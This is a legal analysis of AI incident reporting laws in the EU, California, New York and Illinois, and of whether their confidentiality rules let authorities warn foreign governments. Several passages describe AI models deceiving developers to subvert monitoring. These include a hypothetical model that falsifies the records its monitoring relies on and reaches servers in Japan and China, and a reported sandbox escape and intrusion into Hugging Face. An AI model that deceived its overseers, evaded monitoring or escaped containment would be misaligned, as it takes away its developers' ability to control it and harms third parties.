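# Can AI incident reports be shared with foreign governments? Confidentiality rules in national reporting laws

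## What do AI incident reporting laws collect, and how do they keep it confidential?

An AI incident report is a notice that a developer files with a public authority after a dangerous event involving its AI system. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring these reports from the companies that build the most powerful models, although the New York and Illinois requirements begin only on 1 January 2027. Each law directs the report to authorities of the place that passed it, but the danger may lie elsewhere. A model running in a data centre in one country can break into computers in another, and the second country's government may learn of it only if the first country's government sends a warning. A warning from one national government to another, or to an international body, is called an interstate notification.

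The same laws restrict, with good reason, what the authority may do with the reports it receives. A report can expose a weakness that attackers could use or reveal a developer's trade secrets, and companies would report less candidly if they expected their reports to become public. Whether the restrictions also prevent a government from notifying another state depends on what the reports contain and what kind of confidentiality the law gives them.

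### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires two groups of providers to report "serious incidents". Article 55(1)(c) covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses. These providers notify national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each member state, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The table below gives the Article 73 deadlines from the compliance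 guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*.

In the United States, the first AI incident reporting laws came from the states. California enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose reporting rules are in *Section 1422* of the General Business Law, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

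| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | "Without undue delay" | Now |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 in the gravest cases | With the Act's high-risk rules, which phase in later |
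| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

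Illinois's 72-hour incident reporting requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 99 brings the whole Act into effect on that date, section 10 delays the published safety framework and the annual audits by a year, and section 15, on incident reports, sets no later date. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) likewise applies the 2028 date only to the framework and audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as applying it to the transparency reports and incident reports too.

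California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois can start earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a long internal investigation does not postpone it. All three states also require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That disclosure goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as a police force, which may not be the office listed in the table. Every frontier developer has to report, but in California and Illinois only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to do so.

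California's office can designate a federal law as equivalent to the state's own reporting rules. A developer that opts into that law then satisfies SB 53 and may not have to send California a report, though New York would still require a copy. If the federal government ever adopts such a law, federal records rules will matter for reports that California never receives.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

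The three states share a definition of the critical safety incident, which New York sets out in what the New York State Senate publishes as *Section 1420*. Any one of four events is enough:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm follows from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
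3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

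So three of the four events require harm that has already happened. Only the one about deception covers the risk of future harm, and summaries of the law tend to omit it. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the Californian broadcaster KQED, described the duty as covering only incidents that "kill or injure someone or that cause catastrophic harm". SB 53 adds to the confusion because its chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition, under which the theft of weights counts even if it damages only property. That definition determines which employees the law protects, not what a developer must report.

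### How little a report has to contain

California's reporting form has four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. New York's form has the same four. Illinois requires its agency to create a form with all four, but requires only the first three in a developer's own disclosure.

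These rules don't require a developer to supply logs, a technical cause, a remedy, or a list of the systems and countries affected. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by the legal research institute LawAI, adds that nothing in SB 53 authorises the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, includes adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure. New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*). The EU duty is already broader. It covers "relevant information" about the incident and possible corrective measures,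 and the Commission has published a template for reporting them.

A report with little detail is less likely to contain a trade secret, so there is less to protect, but it may also contain nothing that an engineer in another country could act on. Reports that a model deceived its developer are probably an exception. To give proper "reasons the incident qualifies," the developer has to explain how the model misled it and why that raises the risk of a catastrophe. That explanation is the part another government would want and the company would be most anxious to keep private.

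### Exemption, secrecy and sharing

To call these reports "confidential" is to run together three rules that do quite different things.

In California, incident reports are "exempt from the California Public Records Act", and New York and Illinois exempt theirs from their own freedom-of-information laws. Authorities in these states therefore don't have to release the reports when a member of the public asks for them.

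A duty of secrecy forbids officials to disclose to anyone the information they obtained in their work. Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes such a duty on the Commission and the national authorities.

A sharing clause sets out who an authority may share a report with, and on what conditions. California's and Illinois's clauses list the recipients by name or type, while New York's is looser. The EU Act has a sharing clause for certain third countries, meaning countries outside the EU.

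Only the duty of secrecy is a prohibition on its face. The exemption is the one that people most often mistake for a prohibition. A public-records law gives anyone the right to demand documents from the state, and the exemption only removes that right for one class of document. The office may refuse a journalist's request, but it may also brief the Governor, and nothing in the exemption prevents it from briefing a ministry in Tokyo. The California Legislature's reasons for the exemption fit this reading. The state constitution requires findings whenever a statute limits public access to official records, and in section 6 of SB 53 the Legislature found that the reports might endanger people, or hinder efforts to respond to an incident, "if disclosed to the public". A private message between two governments is not a disclosure to the public, and it may well be part of the response.

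A developer's lawyer could reply that the Legislature would not have needed to authorise sending the reports to the Governor if officials were already free to send them anywhere. That is a fair point, but it concerns the sharing clause and what to infer from the recipients it leaves out. The exemption itself does not bar California from warning Japan, so any prohibition would have to come from the sharing clause, trade-secret law, or the limits on what a US state may do abroad.

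One passage in SB 53 comes close to a duty of secrecy. The Office of Emergency Services must take "all necessary precautions" to ensure that only staff with "a specific need to know" see "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". The passage directly follows a rule on the periodic summaries in which large developers describe the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, so it may cover only those summaries. But an incident report about an internally used model is also, in ordinary English, a report related to internal use. Illinois has copied the passage, while New York's version requires "reasonable" precautions and refers to "authorized" personnel. Even if the passage covers incident reports, it restricts who sees them and leaves open whether the office may describe the danger to others in its own words.

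On its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES tells developers and the public that they can "confidentially submit" both incident reports and risk summaries through a portal. SB 53 uses the word "confidentially" only for the summaries. The wording on the page does not create a duty of secrecy, but a company that objected to onward sharing would certainly quote it.

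The exemptions also have limits. California's covers only reports that developers submit to the Office of Emergency Services, so only the general rules on police records could protect an urgent 24-hour disclosure to a county sheriff. In New York, a report remains exempt after the state's office has passed it to another governmental entity, but the exemption is from New York's own public-records law. A Japanese ministry that received the report would answer requests under Japanese law. To keep the report confidential in Japan, New York would need a confidentiality arrangement, an agreement in which the receiving authority promises to protect what it receives.

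### What an authority can pass on

Onward sharing means that an authority passes a report, or only some of the information in it, to another body. The most intrusive form is sharing the full report, including the developer's name and account of what went wrong. This gives the recipient the most information to work with but also carries the most risk, particularly where the receiving government has close ties to the developer's competitors.

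Alternatively, the authority can write its own short warning. Two or three sentences might be enough to explain that a frontier model has learned to falsify its activity records, list the addresses of the machines it has reached, and describe the signs operators should look for. The warning can leave out the developer's name and the details of its monitoring system. Readers may sometimes still be able to identify the developer, because few companies train models of this size, but the warning reveals far less than the full report. It also raises the legal question of whether a clause on transmitting "reports" applies to a text the authority wrote itself.

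The state laws already require anonymised statistics. California's office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028, and the Illinois agency by 1 January 2029. These reports go to the legislature and the governor, and they must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A foreign government could learn from them how often incidents happen, though anonymity will offer little protection if there is only one incident in a year. The reports come too late to serve as warnings, since an incident that California's office reviews in February 2027 may not appear in the statistics until January 2028.

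### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company in California uses an unreleased frontier model internally to write code and run experiments. The company finds that the model has been deceiving it by falsifying records that the company's monitoring depends on. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it, and the company concludes that it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company also finds that the model reached servers in Japan and China. As far as anyone knows, nobody has died or been injured.

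The hypothetical incident narrowly qualifies as a critical safety incident, under the deception category. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and the category for harm from a catastrophic risk requires the catastrophe to have happened. The deception category applies because a frontier model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert monitoring, outside any evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and the hypothetical stipulates that this materially increased the risk. In a real case, the increase in risk would be the weak element. LawAI calls it a judgment that "a developer cannot make with confidence", and a company that preferred not to report could decide that the risk had grown, but not materially. The company has 15 days to report to California and, once the New York and Illinois laws apply to it, 72 hours to report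 to those states.

This result doesn't depend on Japan or China, because the definition doesn't mention geography and none of the four items on the form covers where an incident had its effects. The company could describe the falsified records, tick the box for internal use and leave out both countries. California would then have a valid report about a dangerous model without knowing that there was any foreign government to warn.

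Breaking into someone else's computers does not by itself make an AI incident reportable under California's SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local. The threshold may change because Executive Order N-9-26 directs California's Government Operations Agency to recommend a new definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents of this type.

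In the EU, it is arguable whether the hypothetical company must report at all. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nothing in the hypothetical clearly fits this definition. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind companies or courts, add "serious cybersecurity breaches" and give as examples "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters and cyberattacks". A model that has got onto other people's servers might have exfiltrated its own parameters or carried out a cyberattack.

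The company's second objection would be that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and this one has never been released. LawAI argues for interpreting the reporting duty according to its purpose, but concedes that it is unclear whether the Act covers models used only internally, even when they have effects inside the EU. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but that incident involved both an internal model and one that OpenAI released to the public in July, which gave the Act a basis to apply. The hypothetical involves only the internal model, and the servers it reached are in Japan and China.

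## Which international agreements would require states to tell each other about AI incidents?

No international agreement clearly requires one state to warn another about an AI incident as such. The closest is a promise the United States and China made in September 2026 to set up a channel for these warnings, but neither government has published rules for using it. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI obliges its parties to exchange information, but only "as appropriate". If an AI incident caused a nuclear accident or an epidemic, that accident or epidemic could trigger the older notification duties in those fields.

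How much an agreement asks for matters a good deal for confidentiality, since a one-paragraph alert exposes far less than a full incident report.

| Arrangement | Does it bind states? | Who receives the information | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel, agreed September 2026 | No | The other government | A short alert |
| International call of 21 September 2026 | No | Other governments | Probably a report, since the call speaks of "reports" |
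| Singapore's pilot, proposed October 2026 | No | Undecided | A record with agreed details |
| OECD reporting framework | No | Whoever adopts the framework decides | A structured record |
| Network of national AI institutes | No | Other institutes | Nothing in particular |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 25 | Yes, once in force for a state that has ratified it | Other parties | A short alert |
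| Draft superintelligence agreement, published November 2025 | Not adopted; would bind as a treaty | Bodies run by a coalition of states | Continuous monitoring, which goes beyond any report |

### The US–China incident channel

The United States proposed the channel a few days before Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the discussions.

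Both governments announced the outcome when the visit ended on 25 September. In the seventh item of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which also covers a new AI dialogue, the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) has almost the same sentence, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, but with "SI incidents" in place of "AI incidents". SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so the two terms probably mean the same thing. A lawyer could still argue that an "SI incident" has to involve an especially powerful system.

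According to the American text, the countries "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel. In November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something they had agreed to build.

Neither sentence specifies what would trigger a notification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. This was still unclear seven weeks later, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent expected either government to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. The EU AI Act also uses the term "serious incident", but nothing suggests that Bessent meant the Act's definition. In the hypothetical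 case of the Californian model that falsified its records and reached servers in China, American officials could notify China or stay silent without breaking their word.

The published wording also leaves open what a warning must contain. Two sentences sent to Beijing would satisfy it, and so would a telephone call. A government can therefore leave out whatever its secrecy rules protect, which helps to keep the warning lawful. However, a warning could also be too vague to act on and still meet the requirement.

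The statements don't name an operator either. This matters for the United States because California's incident reports go to a state emergency office, while the channel runs between national governments. The US operator can't pass on these reports unless they, or the gist of them, first reach the federal government.

Neither sentence mentions confidentiality. Neither country has promised to protect what it learns from the other's warnings, and there is no originator control, which would stop a recipient from passing on a warning without the sender's consent. A developer could fairly object that its government was about to describe a weakness in its model to a rival state without any assurance about who would read the description. According to the Chinese statement, the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the statement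 contains no such commitment for AI.

According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. On that argument, the lack of an agreed trigger for notification is itself a danger. If China found an American model on its servers and had heard nothing, it could not tell whether Washington was hiding something or had judged the incident too minor to mention. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expected cooperation to begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, which is roughly what a short alert contains.

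### What the November meeting settled

The Chinese statement said the next exchange under the AI dialogue would take place "in November 2026", while the American one said "by" then. When a reporter at a press conference on 8 October asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be, the spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a short item from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Bessent also hoped to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

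The two presidents met on 19 November. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent described a different result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Neither account mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue.

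Trump and Xi did talk about AI in November, and their meeting may have been the promised "exchange". Officials may also have met without announcing it. But the public accounts of the leaders' meeting add no trigger, format, operator or confidentiality rule to what the governments published in September, and the agreement on military decisions does not cover incident warnings. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

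In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which gives reason to doubt that a binding text will come from that meeting. A bilateral channel is compatible with his position because it regulates no company. A treaty that obliged the United States to hand over incident reports would be harder to reconcile with it.

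### Singapore's voluntary pilot

On 28 October 2026, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway, Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, instead proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing AI incident reports across borders. Wong's office published his remarks, and EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes the plan. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, test the process, and then decide whether a wider arrangement was workable. Wong called the approach "practical and flexible".

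Governments, businesses and others that use AI would submit the reports. Most current information about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that build them, and Wong argued that users run into failures that developers' reports may miss. The pilot would include near misses, in which nobody comes to harm, and events that fall below existing legal thresholds. Wong drew on aviation, where investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes.

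This choice of source could avoid much of the confidentiality problem, because the restrictions in California's SB 53 and its counterparts apply to what developers file with an authority. If the hypothetical Californian model broke into a hospital's servers in Japan, the hospital could describe the break-in to the Japanese government without disclosing the report the developer filed in California. Duties to patients or a contract with an AI supplier might still limit what the hospital could say. It also could not explain the cause, since only the developer would know that the model had been falsifying its records.

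Wong also said that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. That assurance makes the pilot easier to join, but it leaves all national secrecy rules unchanged. Participation would be voluntary, and Wong did not specify whether reports would go to the other governments or to a shared body. A one-paragraph alert might be enough for a near miss, but to compare incidents, countries would need every report to cover the same agreed points.

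Finland and Norway said in their statement that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

Wong had already endorsed a broader appeal on 21 September. According to EconoTimes, it urged governments to coordinate standards and "share reports of serious safety incidents", and asked UN member states to consider an international institution. This is the most explicit call for sharing reports among the political texts. Taken literally, it would have authorities share the documents that the reporting laws protect most carefully, but it gives them no legal power to do so.

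### The OECD and the network of AI institutes

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing AI incidents in the same way everywhere. The framework is voluntary and does not oblige governments to send their reports to the OECD or to anyone else. It could spare governments a long argument over what a report should contain, and Singapore's pilot would need something similar. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it compiles the monitor from news reports, so the monitor will not pick up an incident known only to a developer and a regulator.

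The second forum is the network of national AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore but not China, launched it in November 2024. The network's founding statement covers research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries, and its members have run joint tests of models. The institutes' staff already know each other and could understand a technical warning quickly. But each institute has only the information its own law allows it to obtain, and membership does not release its staff from a duty of secrecy.

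### What already binds states

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, and Japan signed in 2025. The convention's duties bind a state only after that state ratifies it.

Under Article 25, on cooperation, parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. "Shall" makes this a legal duty, unlike anything in the US–China statements, but "as appropriate" removes most of its force because each party decides for itself whether an exchange is appropriate. Article 25 sets no deadline, does not mention incidents, and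 doesn't specify whether to send a document or a summary. A short alert to the other parties would therefore comply. A party that sent nothing would be hard to fault, unless perhaps it knew of a grave danger to people in another party's territory and had no reason to stay silent.

The convention is also a poor fit for the hypothetical case. It covers harm to rights and democratic institutions, and a model that has reached a foreign server may not have caused any such harm yet. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. China, where some of the servers are, did not take part in the negotiations.

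General international law may require states to warn each other even without an AI treaty. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, because Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on transboundary harm that require a state to notify others of an emergency "without delay". The articles allow a state to withhold industrial secrets, but it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, which is similar to sending a short alert instead of a full report.

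The Commission's articles would be a weak basis for an AI warning system because they are not a treaty and cover only harm through "physical consequences". They might apply if a model disabled a dam's controls and flooded a valley across the border, but probably not if it merely copied itself onto a computer there. In an emergency, governments could take too long to agree on the cases in between.

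### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most demanding proposal is also the furthest from adoption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI development from advancing towards systems much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such systems as a threat to human survival, and they concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

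The draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and its authorities would monitor those runs. The reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the proposed limit, so no one could lawfully train a new model that those laws cover. Incidents could still happen because existing models would remain in use, but the agreement would work mainly by preventing dangerous models and only secondarily by sharing information about incidents.

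States would therefore mostly share information about compliance. The coalition would locate AI chips through mandatory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections, and track new ones as factories produce them. Any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. A technical body would coordinate the checks under an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China.

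An incident alert works only if the recipient believes the sender. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties will not believe one another, so they want inspectors in the data centre. A one-paragraph notice would not give the other side the assurance the agreement is meant to provide, and even a full incident report would only be the developer's own account. Inspections put more secrets at risk, however, because an inspector who can tell what a company's chips are doing may learn things that would never appear in California's four-item form. The proposal lists the risk of "leaking sensitive information due to verification" among its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will reduce the number of inspections, but the coalition would still have to develop those mechanisms.

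### Political commitments, treaties and domestic secrecy

A political commitment is a promise between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding. A government that breaks one may lose trust, but the commitment does not amend a statute. If the President of the European Commission promised at a summit to warn Japan of every serious AI incident, officials in the AI Office would still be under the same duty of secrecy, and an official who disclosed protected information could not use the promise as a defence.

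A political commitment can still matter where the law leaves officials a choice, as a public-records exemption does. If nothing else prevents sharing, the commitment gives the authority a reason to share information it is already free to share. The US–China channel can work this way for some information, but it cannot authorize officials to share the rest.

The US–China agreement is probably political rather than legally binding, although a document does not need the title "treaty" to bind states. In the *Aegean Sea* case of 1978, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and the circumstances in which the governments drew it up. But the US and China issued separate statements in different words, with no stated duty to send any particular warning. Even if those statements created a legal obligation, it would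 be hard to say what it required.

A treaty legally binds a state towards the other parties, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the state may not invoke its own law to excuse a breach. Each state's own law determines whether the treaty overrides its secrecy rules. In the United Kingdom, a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament legislates. If a statute forbade an official to send a warning that a treaty required, the official would have to obey the statute, and the country would breach the treaty. In France, Article 55 of the constitution ranks a ratified and published treaty above ordinary statutes, provided that the other party applies it too.

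The US constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, above state law, but courts apply a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning it takes effect without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the treaty obligations at issue were not self-executing and that the President could not impose them on Texas by memorandum. A treaty on AI warnings would need clear wording, or an act of Congress, to override a restriction in California's law. Executive agreements, which presidents conclude without the Senate's two-thirds vote, raise further questions about federal power.

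Whether a treaty overrides national secrecy rules depends as much on its wording as on the constitution. A duty to share information "in accordance with domestic law" would leave every secrecy rule intact, even if the duty were binding. Vague duties have a similar effect. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act, so the Council of Europe convention could in principle prevail over the Act's duty of secrecy. But a court applies one rule over another only when the two conflict, and a duty to exchange information "as appropriate" hardly conflicts with a duty to keep some of it secret. An authority could comply with both by sending a warning without the confidential details.

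## May EU authorities pass a serious incident report to a country outside the Union?

An EU authority may give a serious incident report to a regulator outside the Union only if they have a confidentiality arrangement, and no such arrangement for AI incidents is publicly known. For now, the full report has to stay in the Union unless the developer agrees to release it. A short warning that leaves out the confidential details is probably lawful without an arrangement, although the law could be read the opposite way.

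That text is Article 78 of the EU AI Act. Paragraph 1 imposes a duty of secrecy, and paragraph 2 limits what authorities may collect. Paragraph 3 protects police and border systems, paragraph 4 preserves existing powers to issue warnings, and paragraph 5 covers sharing with third countries.

### How reports come under Article 78

Article 78 covers information that authorities obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities", which plainly includes incident reports. For general-purpose models, the Act explicitly requires officials to follow "the confidentiality obligations set out in Article 78", whether or not the information contains a trade secret. This requirement covers the documentation that providers must keep for the AI Office (Article 53(7)) and what providers of models with systemic risk send in, including their serious incident reports (Article 55(3)). According to act legal,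 the Commission has also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Reports on high-risk systems go to more recipients, all of them inside the Union. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider notifies the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. That authority must immediately notify the Commission through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, even if it has taken no action itself. If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority must also notify the national bodies that protect those rights.

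The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a package of amendments to the Act, changed this route for some systems but left Articles 53, 55, 73 and 78 as they were. The EU published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). With some exceptions, the AI Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms. When one of these systems is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which must "promptly transmit the relevant information" to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its system injures someone in Spain,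 the AI Office must inform Ireland, but the provision does not mention informing Spain or any country outside the Union.

Few Article 73 reports will arrive soon, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as policing and migration control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 itself, but the duty to report will cover few systems until the classification rules apply.

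The Commission's guidance on Article 73 doesn't allow authorities to send reports abroad either. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced the draft for public comment. The draft explains what providers must report and, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), aims to align with international initiatives such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. But the EU can align its categories with the OECD's without sharing confidential documents, and guidance cannot widen the exceptions in Article 78.

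### What officials must keep secret

Paragraph 1 requires the Commission, the market surveillance authorities, the private bodies that certify products, and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation" to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. They must do so "in such a manner as to protect, in particular" intellectual property and trade secrets, the effective implementation of the Act, public and national security, the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings, and classified information. The only stated exception is for trade secrets, in cases set out in the EU Trade Secrets Directive, such as whistleblowing.

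Unlike California's public-records exemption, this paragraph restricts what officials may disclose. An official could breach it by sending a private email to a ministry in Tokyo as well as by issuing a press release.

Even so, facts in the file that the developer has already published are no longer confidential, so officials do not have to keep them secret. An official could also argue that the words "in such a manner as to protect" limit the duty to protecting the listed interests, so a warning that harms none of them respects confidentiality. A developer would answer that "in particular" makes the list illustrative, so information can be confidential for other reasons too. The developer's consent would settle most of this argument, since the secrets are mainly its own, but the authority would still have to protect security and any pending investigation.

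The security interest can be a reason to share a report or to withhold it. If a model has spread to servers in Japan, warning the Japanese authorities early could help stop it before it reaches Europe. But telling a hostile government how the model evaded its monitoring could harm security.

Paragraph 2 limits how much information an authority holds and can therefore share. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and exercise their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The AI Office therefore could not ask a developer for extra technical detail merely because Japan would find it useful. If Japan asked about an incident years later, the AI Office might already have deleted the data.

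A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the Act for letting companies invoke trade secrecy "with little evidentiary burden" while offering no built-in way to settle the resulting disputes. The Omnibus has since given the AI Office power to decide how much of the Office's file a company facing enforcement action may see. That procedure is for the company's defence and does not settle whether information in an incident report is too secret to share with a foreign government. An official who doubts a company's claim of secrecy must still decide whether it is valid and risk a lawsuit.

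The Omnibus also added Article 75a(8), which lets the AI Office use information it obtains through its new investigative powers over AI systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". This restriction covers a developer's answers to follow-up questions asked under those powers, but not the initial incident report, which arrives under a different article. Article 1 of the Act describes the aim as protection against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union", so a developer could object that protecting Japan is a different purpose. The AI Office could reply that Article 78(5) is part of the same Regulation, so an exchange that meets its conditions is a permitted use.

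### The special rule for police and border systems

Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. It applies to high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement and migration control when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use them. If disclosure "would jeopardise public and national security interests", officials must first consult the authority that supplied the information and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). The provision is badly worded and could also mean that officials must always consult the supplying authority, and that the conditions about police use and security apply only to consulting the deployer.

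On either interpretation, the rule requires consultation but not consent, so it falls short of originator control. If Spain gave the AI Office information about a Spanish police system and objected to sending it to Japan, paragraph 3 would not let Spain block the transfer. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of connected products, is stricter. Its confidentiality article, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, forbids disclosure "without the prior agreement" of the authority that supplied the information.

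Paragraph 3 also excludes "sensitive operational data" from these exchanges. When a police or migration authority is the provider of the system, the technical documentation must stay on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. A report that reproduced such documentation could hardly be sent abroad in full. These restrictions do not affect the hypothetical model from California, which a private company uses to write code.

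### Can an authority warn a third country without an arrangement?

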